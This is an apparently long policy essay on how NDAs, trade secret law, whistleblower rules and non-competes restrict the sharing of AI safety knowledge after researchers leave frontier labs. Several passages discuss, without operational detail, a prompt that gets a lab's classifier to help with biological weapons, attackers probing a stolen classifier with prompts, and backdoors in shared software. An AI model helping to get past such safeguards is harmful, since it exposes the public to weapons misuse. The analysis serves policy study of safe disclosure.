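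The release from the non-disparagement clause mostly left confidentiality obligations unchanged. One former employee noticed he was now free to criticize OpenAI but apparently still couldn't reveal that he had promised not to, so he wrote to the company for permission. Another, who later worked on testing AI models, thought ordinary confidentiality agreements held back more criticism than the non-disparagement clause did. Criticism based on anything she had seen inside the company would break her confidentiality agreement, so the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information.

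In July whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, Whistleblower Network News reported. An SEC rule forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission to speak to the authorities. OpenAI said in response to the allegations that its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

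Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns, according to AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024 and a revised version in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier company, though AIWI had given OpenAI detailed advice on the earlier one. In November 2025 Anthropic had reporting channels for its staff but no public whistleblowing policy. It told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to share more soon (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025).

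### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

A month before the exit agreements became public, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Press reports said the company accused him of leaking information. In June 2024 he gave his account of the firing to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

Aschenbrenner said he had sent three outside researchers a document he had written, for their comments, on the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said he had first checked it for anything sensitive, and that people at OpenAI often shared safety ideas this way. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public, because OpenAI had announced a four-year timetable for his team in 2023.

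He believed the deeper reason was a memo he had sent to board members, in which he argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said the company told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July that his concerns had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

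Neither side has published the document, and no court has considered the dispute. On either account, though, OpenAI treated sharing a safety document with outside researchers as misconduct. It didn't need to prove that he had broken a contract, because employers in California can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason.

In essays he published that June, Aschenbrenner urged the labs to guard their most important research far more tightly. He evidently thought that a company could keep its training methods secret and still discuss safety plans with three outsiders. OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns doesn't clearly allow such discussions. It lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct that staff can report, along with violations of the company's AI safety policies.

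### Who may receive a warning

Several laws protect people who disclose confidential information for a good reason. Most protect only disclosures about certain subjects to certain recipients.

| Rule | Subject of the disclosure | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|---|
| DTSA immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | A suspected violation of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; a court, under seal |
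| SEC whistleblower rule | A possible violation of securities law | The SEC |
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
| US common-law privilege | Public health or safety, a crime or civil wrong, or another matter of substantial public concern | No fixed list |
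| EU trade secrets directive, Article 5 | Misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, to protect the public interest; also free expression and other legitimate interests | No fixed list |
| EU whistleblower directive | A breach of EU law in listed areas, now including the AI Act | The employer and public authorities; the public in limited circumstances |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | A crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety, or certain other wrongs | The employer, lawyers and listed regulators; others on stricter conditions |

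The DTSA immunity is the most important protection in the United States because it applies to every federal and state trade secret law. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, or they can't collect punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the DTSA. But its wording covers only liability under trade secret law and does not mention breach of contract. Employees also have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance manager carried boxes of documents out of the office and gave them to his lawyer. He said he wanted to report wrongdoing, but the judge refused to dismiss the company's suit at the outset because nothing yet established what he had taken or what he meant to do with it.

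Sprankling argues in *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* that the immunity does not help a researcher who has found something dangerous but legal. Because AI is not comprehensively regulated, he says, a whistleblower may have no violation to report, however serious the danger. The common-law privilege does cover dangers to public health and safety, but a judge decides whether it applies by weighing such things as the reason for the disclosure and how the person got the information. Few researchers would want to rely on it, because that decision comes only after they have disclosed.

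SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, closes part of this gap in California. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop employees who handle the risk of serious safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger, even if the developer has broken no law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any job, but it requires a suspected violation of law and lets employers enforce the confidentiality of trade secrets.

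European law is more flexible. Article 5 of the EU trade secrets directive requires courts to reject a claim if the defendant revealed wrongdoing to protect the public interest, even if the wrongdoing was legal. In the UK, a contract can't take away a worker's right to make a protected disclosure, and a danger to anyone's health or safety is enough to justify one.

English judges have accepted that the public interest can justify disclosing confidential information even if nobody has done anything wrong. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines for the police gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed publication because drivers might be convicted on false readings. A researcher in London who knew that a safety test gave false results could make a similar argument,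 though a judge might ask why she hadn't gone to a regulator first.

### Warning an authority and teaching a lab

Nearly all these rules are meant for people who warn an authority about a danger, and they do much less for someone who wants to teach another lab how to prevent it. Congress based the DTSA immunity largely on the work of the law professor Peter Menell, who reasoned that officials and lawyers could investigate wrongdoing without competitors seeing the secret. Sharing a technique with a competing lab would cause the exposure that the immunity was designed to avoid.

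In June 2024, a group of mostly current and former OpenAI employees accepted the same limit in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns with the public, regulators and independent experts, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. Two signatories who had left OpenAI, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, according to AIWI. They are free to use their general skill and knowledge there, but the letter's proposal wouldn't have allowed them to bring OpenAI's trade secrets.

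The distinction is harder to apply when the same fact reveals both a safety problem and a technique other labs could use. If the researcher tells an official that Lab A could block many more dangerous requests by changing one setting, she has to disclose the setting to prove it. She may do so in confidence as part of a report on a suspected violation. But the official can't pass it on to other labs, because a federal statute makes it a crime for government employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. California also exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public records law. The government may act against Lab A because of the report, but the other labs won't learn the method.

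Some disclosures of safety knowledge neither report a violation nor teach a competitor a technique. Aschenbrenner's document, as he described it, was one of these. He wanted experts to tell him whether his ideas were any good. Researchers need that kind of help constantly, but none of the American rules clearly protects asking for it. In Europe he could have cited free expression or another legitimate interest under Article 5, but a judge would have had to agree that those terms cover an ordinary request for comments.

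### Arguments over wider exceptions

Sprankling wants Congress to grant immunity to anyone who confidentially tells a designated official about an AI trade secret, if they have reason to believe the secret poses a significant risk to public health or safety. This would protect more people than SB 53 does and would cover risks that are not catastrophic. But the immunity would cover disclosure only to officials, so it would not make it easier to share safety techniques with other labs.

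Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, examines bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan that would make frontier developers publish their safety protocols but let them redact trade secrets. He gives the example of a developer that invents an efficient safety test which any competitor could copy once it knew the basic premise. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving the public unable to judge whether the test was adequate. He proposes barring companies from withholding information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or the measures against it, and allowing the state to challenge redactions.

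Such a disclosure would also teach competitors something, which raises a constitutional problem that Hattingh has to address. Trade secrets count as property, and the government may have to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could not freely publish pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but could publish data submitted when no such promise applied. Hattingh concludes that states should write the exception into their AI laws before companies come to rely on secrecy. SB 53, as enacted, still allows developers to redact trade secrets.

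Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, oppose such exceptions. They also want to inform the public, but expect that exempting areas of public interest from trade secret law would cause uncertainty, cover too much and achieve too little. They would rather give outside parties a role in AI transparency and appoint stewards for the public interest.

Their first two objections are strong when applied to safety techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and more profitable, so a lab and a departing researcher could honestly disagree about whether a safety exception covered it. The researcher would again have to guess what a judge would decide. A short list of recipients, like the one in SB 53, avoids much of that uncertainty. The objections are weaker against Sprankling's proposal, since a lab suffers little harm if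 an official receives too much information in confidence. Letting other labs learn a method would require different rules, which advocates of an exception for safety research have tried to write.

### The settings and the weakness

The researcher's NDA and trade secret law both cover the unpublished settings, and no American exception clearly lets her give them to the rival, the university or the nonprofit. She might be able to show them to an authority. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If Lab A announced that its classifier blocked almost every request for help with a pathogen, and she knew it had relaxed the threshold until many got through, the settings would be evidence of a violation. She could take them to the state attorney general, but she couldn't publish them.

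She has a better case for reporting the weakness in the safeguards, because it is itself a danger. She should tell Lab A first, if she hasn't already, since it can fix the problem soonest. If Lab A does nothing, she could probably report the weakness to the attorney general under SB 53 if the prompt gets the model to give serious help with a biological weapon, but not if it only makes the model insult people. She would be safer reporting it before her last day, because SB 53 protects employees and it is less clear how far it protects someone who has already resigned.

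The nonprofit and the rival are not on the American lists of recipients. She can advise either one to test for well-known kinds of attack, because that is general skill, but she probably breaks her NDA if she describes the prompt itself. If the rival's classifier has the same weakness, the rival's users would stay exposed until its own testers found the prompt or Lab A chose to share it through the Frontier Model Forum.

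## Non-compete clauses and paid leave

Trade secret law and NDAs restrict what the researcher may disclose or use. A non-compete restricts where she may work, so it delays the transfer of everything she knows, including the unpublished settings, the published method, her general skill and whatever she learned before joining Lab A. Lab A doesn't have to prove that any of this is secret, so a non-compete is much easier to use than a trade secret claim, but it is also much less precise.

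Employers delay a departing employee in three main ways:

- A non-compete starts when the job ends. It bars her from working for competitors for a period, and in the UK and most of the United States the employer doesn't have to pay her meanwhile.
- A notice period runs from her resignation to her last day of employment. She keeps her salary and may have to keep working.
- Garden leave keeps her on the payroll but away from work, usually during the notice period.

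Someone on garden leave is still an employee and normally may not work for anyone else. A six-month non-compete would let the researcher start at the university the day after she left Lab A, because the university isn't a competitor, but with six months of garden leave she couldn't start there until the leave ended. Her invention assignment clause would also still apply during the leave, so Lab A might claim an idea she had at home in the fourth month.

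### The United States

California voids non-competes under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code, the statute that defeated Wave Loch's claim to Alleshouse's patents. The rule dates from 1872. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court applied it to a tax manager whose contract barred him from serving certain former clients for eighteen months. The court refused to make an exception for narrow or reasonable restrictions. The main statutory exception covers people who sell a business, so a non-compete could bind the founder of a safety startup that a lab buys.

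Since January 2024, section 16600.5 has extended the ban to contracts signed anywhere, at any time. An employer may not try to enforce such a clause, and a worker can sue for damages and legal fees if it does.

Courts outside California don't have to apply its ban on non-competes. Michael Hermalyn, an executive at the betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had signed a one-year non-compete governed by Massachusetts law. In 2024 he joined a competitor's Los Angeles office and argued that California law now protected him. A federal appeals court in Boston applied Massachusetts law and upheld an order that barred him from competing anywhere in the United States, including California. A researcher with a non-compete from another state therefore can't rely on escaping it by moving to San Francisco.

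In April 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, adopted a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, holding that the agency had no power to make such a rule. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and now pursues individual employers. Even the FTC's ban would have allowed garden leave on full pay, because the worker is still employed.

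State laws on non-competes differ. Minnesota has banned new ones since July 2023. New York's governor vetoed a ban that December. Massachusetts generally limits them to a year and requires the employer to pay half the worker's salary or provide some other agreed benefit. Florida loosened its rules in 2025 to allow non-competes and garden leave of up to four years for well-paid employees. Other states ban non-competes only for workers below a certain salary, which was about $123,000 for employees in Washington State in 2025, so these bans don't cover most researchers at frontier labs, who earn far more.

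### The United Kingdom and Europe

In the UK, a non-compete is unenforceable unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. The employer must have a legitimate interest to protect, such as trade secrets or client relationships, and wanting to avoid competition is not enough. The clause may go no further than that interest requires. According to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025), a court would uphold a non-compete longer than twelve months only in exceptional circumstances.

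A badly drafted clause may still bind the employee. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), a recruiter's six-month non-compete was too broad because it would have stopped her from owning even a few shares in a competitor. The UK Supreme Court deleted the offending words and enforced the rest.

Challenging a clause is also risky, because the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs. The Department for Business and Trade is concerned that people obey clauses no court would enforce. It estimates that about five million employees in Great Britain have a non-compete, which typically lasts around six months.

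France, Germany and Italy require employers to pay workers during a non-compete. In Germany, the payment must be at least half of the worker's previous earnings, and the non-compete can last at most two years.

The UK government has promised to reform non-competes but has not decided how. In 2023 an earlier government said it would cap them at three months, but it never legislated. The current government's options include a cap, a full ban and a ban below a salary threshold. The last option would leave out most AI researchers unless the government combined it with a cap.

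In September 2026, 22 founders and executives published an open letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave. They called labor mobility "a classic collective action problem" (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). Each company would gain if all of them dropped the restrictions, but none wants to go first. On October 9, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that some companies had gone "too far" and announced that the government would legislate (James, 2026, *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). As of that day, he had given no details of the law (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*). The Budget has since given employers little more clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

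Ingham (2026), in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*, reports that finance and consulting groups want the government to reform non-competes rather than abolish them. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, predicts that employers would respond to a ban with more garden leave. Finance and big technology companies already have room to do this because they often require up to eighteen months' notice, according to Lyon (2026), in *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses*.

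More garden leave would mean more pay for the people kept out of work. But it could make safety researchers less free than they are now, because garden leave blocks moves to universities and nonprofits, which most non-competes would allow. Whether the new law covers notice periods therefore matters as much to them as whether it bans non-competes. The Department for Business and Trade also expects that some employers would respond to a ban by sharing less information among their staff, which could make it harder for safety teams to find out how a model works.

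### Google DeepMind's contracts

In April 2025 Business Insider reported, based on interviews with former employees, that Google DeepMind was using non-competes on some of its UK staff. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, their length depended on seniority and role. Gemini staff who managed no one often had six-month non-competes, and senior researchers could have year-long ones. Some spent the time on garden leave with full pay.

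The best-known critic is Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft. On March 26, 2025, he wrote publicly that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes, and he called the terms an abuse of power. He had an interest in the matter because some of those staff were also asking him for a job. One former employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" Others said they had lost chances at startups that couldn't wait, or had thought about moving to California.

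Google replied that its contracts were in line with market standards and that it used non-competes "selectively to protect our legitimate interests", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). This wording is close to the legal test. A year's restriction might well pass that test for someone who knows the plans for the next Gemini model, but probably not for a junior researcher who has already published most of her work.

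The former employees' published accounts don't make clear whether safety staff had these clauses. A researcher who builds safeguards for Gemini fits the description of the employees who had them, but one who studies how small models work fits it less well. It is also unclear which employers count as competitors. TechRepublic gives OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. A university would rarely qualify, and a nonprofit that tests models probably wouldn't either. However, staff on garden leave could not take jobs anywhere.

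The changes reported since then concern Google's lifelong ban on criticizing the company rather than the non-competes. In November 2026 Google said it would ease the ban for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Steinhorn (2026) adds in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the company is also considering amending existing contracts. About 1,200 London employees are due to vote on a union, which might take up the non-competes, though DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over holiday pay and hours.

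### Evidence on non-competes and job changes

The best-known evidence comes from Michigan, which had banned non-competes since 1905 but repealed the ban in 1985, apparently unintentionally, when it passed a new antitrust law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used the repeal as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009). They used patent records to track when inventors changed employers, and compared those who had worked in Michigan before the repeal with inventors in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states, after allowing for changes in the car industry.

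The fall was steepest among inventors who specialized in a narrow technical field and those whose skills were most useful to their current employer. Safety researchers at frontier labs often fit both descriptions. In a later study of the same repeal, Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh found that inventors, especially those with the most influential work, also became more likely to leave Michigan for states that didn't enforce the clauses. The DeepMind staff who considered moving to California had a similar motive.

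In *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (2023), Matthew Johnson, Kurt Lavetti and Michael Lipsitz compared the earnings and job changes of workers in general before and after US states changed how readily they enforced non-competes between 1991 and 2014. Stricter enforcement reduced both. Going from the enforcement level of one of the most lenient states to that of one of the strictest lowered earnings by about 3% to 4%. Earnings also fell just across the border in neighboring states, where the law hadn't changed, so non-competes affect people who never signed one.

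All three studies measure what happens when the law makes non-competes easier to enforce. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of about 11,500 American workers to study whether the clauses matter even where courts won't enforce them. Workers with non-competes were less likely to change jobs, and more likely to avoid competitors when they did, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They received about as many job offers as other workers, but they often named the non-compete as an important reason for turning a competitor down, even where it was void.

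The workers' beliefs about whether their employer would sue helped predict who turned down an offer. This was a survey, so people who sign non-competes may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. But in an experiment, Prescott and Starr told workers whether their clauses were enforceable, and many changed what they expected to do. Telling a safety researcher in writing that a clause doesn't apply to her could therefore be useful even if the clause is already unenforceable.

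Non-competes have also led some people to leave their technical field for a while to avoid a lawsuit. Marx documented this in *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), using interviews with 52 inventors in speech recognition and a survey of about a thousand engineers. If a safety researcher did that, the field would lose her work as well as her knowledge of Lab A's methods.

Most of this research concerns unpaid non-competes. DeepMind's full pay makes the wait easier on the researcher, but it doesn't shorten the time before she can bring her knowledge to another lab.

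### Effects on innovation

Employers defend non-competes by arguing that a company might invest less in research if its staff could leave with the results. This argument has some support. Annamaria Conti found in 2014 that companies in states that enforced the clauses more strictly took on riskier research projects. The Department for Business and Trade cites a study in which average enforcement, compared with none, was associated with 14% more training in new or improved skills. It also reports the FTC's estimate that a ban might leave research spending unchanged or cut it by as much as 8.1%.

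*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Alison Pei, 2023) used the same changes in state law from 1991 to 2014 to study patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. An average-sized increase in enforceability led to 16% to 19% fewer patents over the following ten years. Large companies spent more on research but still produced fewer inventions, and fewer new businesses started in innovative industries. The reduced movement of workers between companies seems to have outweighed the extra investment.

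Patents are an imperfect guide to AI safety, since labs seldom patent safety techniques, and a method that prevents a disaster may be cited no more often than a minor product improvement. But the fear that labs would stop investing in safety if staff could leave freely seems overstated, because OpenAI and Anthropic built their safety teams in California, which has never allowed them to use non-competes.

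### Gilson's account of Silicon Valley

The law professor Ronald Gilson gave the classic explanation of why a whole region might gain when workers move freely between companies. In the 1970s, the electronics companies along Route 128, a highway around Boston, rivaled those in Silicon Valley, but by the 1990s they had fallen far behind. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies, had attributed this mostly to culture, since engineers in California changed jobs often and talked to people at other companies, while the Boston companies kept more to themselves.

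In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), Gilson argued that the law had shaped the culture. California, unlike Massachusetts, didn't enforce non-competes. Californian companies lost knowledge when engineers left but gained it when they hired new ones, and the region as a whole could move quickly from one technology to the next. No company would have given up its non-competes alone. The 1872 statute unintentionally solved this problem by making them unenforceable for every company. The British founders make much the same argument in their letter.

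Gilson didn't think trade secret law could substitute for a non-compete. Proving that a former employee has used a secret takes a long time and a good deal of evidence, as xAI found, so engineers take most of what they know to their next employer.

Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer tested part of his account in 2006 with monthly survey data. College-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California, and mobility was also high in other Californian clusters. But they found no such difference in other industries, even though section 16600 applies to all of them. The law may matter mainly where engineers can easily combine parts made by different companies, and where nobody knows which design will win.

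Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman object more broadly in *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020). They argue that the two states' laws differed less in practice than Gilson assumed, and that Route 128 declined largely because its companies had committed to minicomputers just before personal computers replaced them. Gilson's account also has a timing problem, since California's rule was a century old before Silicon Valley pulled ahead. The Michigan study avoids these problems by comparing the same inventors before and after a change in the law, but it shows only that non-competes reduce movement and can't show that free movement made Silicon Valley rich.

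For safety techniques, the weaker claim is enough. If non-competes keep specialists in place, they slow the spread of whatever those specialists know.

### Capability knowledge

Non-competes also slow the spread of knowledge about how to make models more powerful. A researcher who has spent three years on Lab A's classifier has probably also learned how Lab A trains its main model. A general ban on non-competes would free the rest of the lab's staff too, only a minority of whom work on safety. The people who left DeepMind for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI mostly took expertise in areas other than safety. Fortune (2026) reported in June that one of them, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on protein structures, had gone to Anthropic.

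Capability knowledge might even spread faster than safety knowledge. A competitor has a commercial reason to adopt a cheaper training method, but it may leave a safety technique unused if the technique slows the product down. Anyone who thinks labs are developing AI too quickly could reasonably conclude that non-competes do some good by slowing other labs' efforts to catch up with the leader.

This is a serious argument against abolishing non-competes for everyone, but it is weaker in practice than it sounds. Several leading labs are in California, where capability knowledge already moves without a contractual delay. Removing the delay in London would mainly affect one more frontier lab. A delay also helps safety only if the lab it benefits is more careful than the labs it slows down, which a contract can't guarantee.

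The argument is weakest when the researcher goes to the university or the nonprofit, which don't train frontier models, and strongest when she goes to the rival after a job that covered both safety and training. An employer that uses non-competes selectively, as Google says it does, could distinguish between these cases.

### The cost of a twelve-month delay

Suppose Lab A were in London and kept the researcher from other work for twelve months. Suppose also that the knowledge of classifiers she may lawfully use, such as her judgment about how to look for good settings, stayed useful for only eighteen months after she stopped work, because the models would have changed too much by then.

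If that knowledge is equally valuable in every month, a twelve-month delay gives a new employer six months of use instead of eighteen, so the delay destroys two-thirds of its value. But the knowledge will probably lose value as models change. If its monthly value falls steadily to zero over the eighteen months, a delay of D months leaves (1 − D/18)² of the total value, so a twelve-month delay destroys eight-ninths.

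| Delay | Value lost if each month is worth the same | Value lost if it falls steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17% | 31% |
| 6 months | 33% | 56% |
| 12 months | 67% | 89% |
| 18 months | 100% | 100% |

If a safety technique stays useful for eighteen months, the three-month cap on non-competes that the British government promised in 2023 would preserve most of its value, while eighteen months' notice spent at home would leave none. The eighteen-month lifespan is an assumption, and a longer one would make any delay matter less. Over a three-year lifespan, a twelve-month delay would lose one-third of the value if each month is worth the same.

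The loss also depends on what the new employer could do without her. If the rival would have worked out the same things in nine months, a twelve-month delay leaves it exposed for nine extra months. The nonprofit might never work them out, in which case it would lose the full twelve months.

Her general skill would still be valuable when she arrived, since it lasts much longer than eighteen months. But a year of her safety work would be lost, and Lab A would have paid her salary for no work. Lab A might think that worthwhile if she were joining the rival and knew the plans for Lab A's next model. If she were going to the nonprofit, Lab A would be paying to delay someone who might have made its own models safer.

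## Exceptions for safety research

A safety carve-out is an exception in a contract or statute that lets people share defined safety knowledge despite the ordinary restrictions. Whistleblower laws let the researcher warn an official that Lab A's classifier is weak, while a carve-out would let her help another lab build a better one.

It could take at least four forms:

- A reuse clause in the employment contract. Lab A would agree in advance that departing staff may use its safety methods elsewhere. This needs no legislation, but it protects only people whose employer agrees to it.
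- A release date. Secrecy would lapse after a fixed period, such as six months. The Ninth Circuit did something similar in the tape recorder case, when it let 3M's former engineers use the detailed specifications after two years.
- An exemption from non-competes and garden leave for people moving to safety work. It would change little in California and a good deal in London.
- A statutory defence. A researcher facing a misappropriation claim could answer that she had shared a safety technique for a safety purpose. Unlike a contract clause, it would protect people whose employers had refused to agree to anything.

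These four options are hypothetical. No lab or legislature seems to have proposed any of them for safety researchers, though several published proposals are similar.

### Existing proposals

The post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests three ways to get more safety work out of the labs. A law could require them to publish some of it. Tax breaks could make up for what a lab loses by publishing research that improves scores on independent safety tests. Auditors bound by NDAs could read all of a lab's safety research and certify that the lab shares enough. The post acknowledges that these ideas are vague and that a duty to publish might be very hard to enforce. The measures would put pressure on labs but would not free departing employees to speak.

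*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay about competition between governments, goes further and argues that states should release the code, training procedures and evaluations behind their alignment methods and keep only capabilities private.

The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, comes closest to legally separating safety secrets from other trade secrets. It would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over errors that arise when professionals use their products, if the developers publish certain documents about the model. Developers could redact only trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Some older state laws make similar exceptions outside AI. Hattingh points out that California exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and that Pennsylvania's rules on storage tanks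 can require a company to disclose environmental information even if it is a trade secret.

These laws give the public or officials access to information, but none lets a former employee take it to a competitor. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a draft bill on sharing between labs, but the bill would remove only the antitrust risk.

A defence for employees would also have to override their contracts. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that AI companies can use broad NDAs to get around a whistleblower statute unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable. If Congress created only a defence to trade secret claims, Lab A could sue the researcher for breach of her NDA instead.

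The case for any safety exception depends on four claims: that safety knowledge can be separated from knowledge of how to make models more powerful, that sharing it lowers total risk, that labs will still develop new techniques, and that a court can apply the exception without letting either side win by relabelling the information.

### Separating safety from capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety technique that also has commercial value. People rate correct and useful answers highly as well as harmless ones, so the same training makes a model both safer and a better product. If labs had adopted an exception for "alignment methods" in 2020, it would have covered one of the main techniques behind commercial chatbots.

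A commenter on the closed-door research post says the same of scalable oversight, which means supervising a model on tasks too hard for people to check directly. The commenter believes scalable oversight makes up a large share of the labs' safety research and is useful enough for capabilities that labs probably don't want to publish it by default.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely the ranking of 26 chat models on various safety benchmarks followed their ranking on general capability. Each model's capability score was based on a dozen standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among popular measures of alignment with human preferences, the correlation with capability was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by language models, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Ordinary capability tests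 had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the paper counted anything below 40% as low.

The models Ren and colleagues studied are now old, and the study examined tests rather than techniques. It shows that more capable models tend to score better on MT-Bench, so a lab can't cite a higher score as proof of safety work. It doesn't show that all safety research makes models more capable, and Ren and colleagues cite methods that made models more robust without necessarily raising their general abilities. They also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capability, which suggests that intuition is a poor basis for drafting an exception.

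Governments have the same problem when they consider working with rivals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let someone plant a backdoor in shared software. They judged two areas particularly suitable for cooperation: shared protocols, and methods of verifying what another party is doing with AI. Cooperating on tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons is riskier, because the tests can contain sensitive information.

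A good historical example is a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. It could do so because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

A classifier is similar in that it sits outside the main model, so knowing how many harmless biology questions went into its training data doesn't help a rival train a more powerful chatbot. A method for stopping a coding model from cheating on tests, by contrast, changes the main model and makes it better at its job. The researcher could therefore explain most of what she knows about the classifier without revealing how Lab A trains its models, but a colleague who worked on the coding model probably couldn't.

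A better safety classifier turns away fewer paying customers, which is largely why its settings qualify as a trade secret. An exception for safety research that excluded everything of commercial value would release almost nothing, so the test for exclusion has to be whether the information makes models more capable.

### Whether sharing lowers risk

Someone who wants help with a pathogen can try every lab's model and needs only one of them to answer. Suppose there are five labs, each of which blocks a given dangerous request 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lets it through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If only one lab improves its classifier to block 99% of the time, the chance falls to 35%. If all five do, it falls to 5%. By this measure, most of the benefit of a better safeguard comes from other labs adopting it.

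The calculation leaves out the chance that shared information helps attackers. It also leaves out models whose weights anyone can download and run without a classifier. Once such a model can give the same help, safeguards at the five labs matter much less.

Computer security specialists have argued about that danger for well over a century. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) explain why his view prevailed in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, that relying on secrecy gives people a false sense of security, and that outsiders can't help find flaws in a system they can't see. They also concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder.

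AI safeguards don't meet Kerckhoffs's standard. An attacker with a copy of Lab A's classifier could test thousands of prompts against it in private and use only the ones that worked. This is a good reason to keep the code and the trained classifier secret, but a weaker reason to protect the list of failed approaches, from which an attacker would learn very little.

Who receives the information also matters. If the researcher tells the rival's safety team about a threshold, few attackers will learn it, whereas all of them can if the university publishes it in a paper. For weaknesses, security researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the developer first and publish after a delay so that the developer can fix the problem. With AI, the private warning would often have to go to several labs, since the same kind of prompt may get past all their safeguards.

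Evaluations are harder to classify. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts information that the British and American government AI safety institutes might give to their counterparts abroad. Thurnherr would share standards for evaluations by default but decide case by case on detailed evaluation methods, because a method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities also works for someone who wants to use them. The category she would guard most closely includes extensive knowledge of how a company develops its models. That might cover much of what the researcher learned at Lab A, although Thurnherr was worried about leaks to hostile states and losing companies' trust, not about a safety specialist changing jobs.

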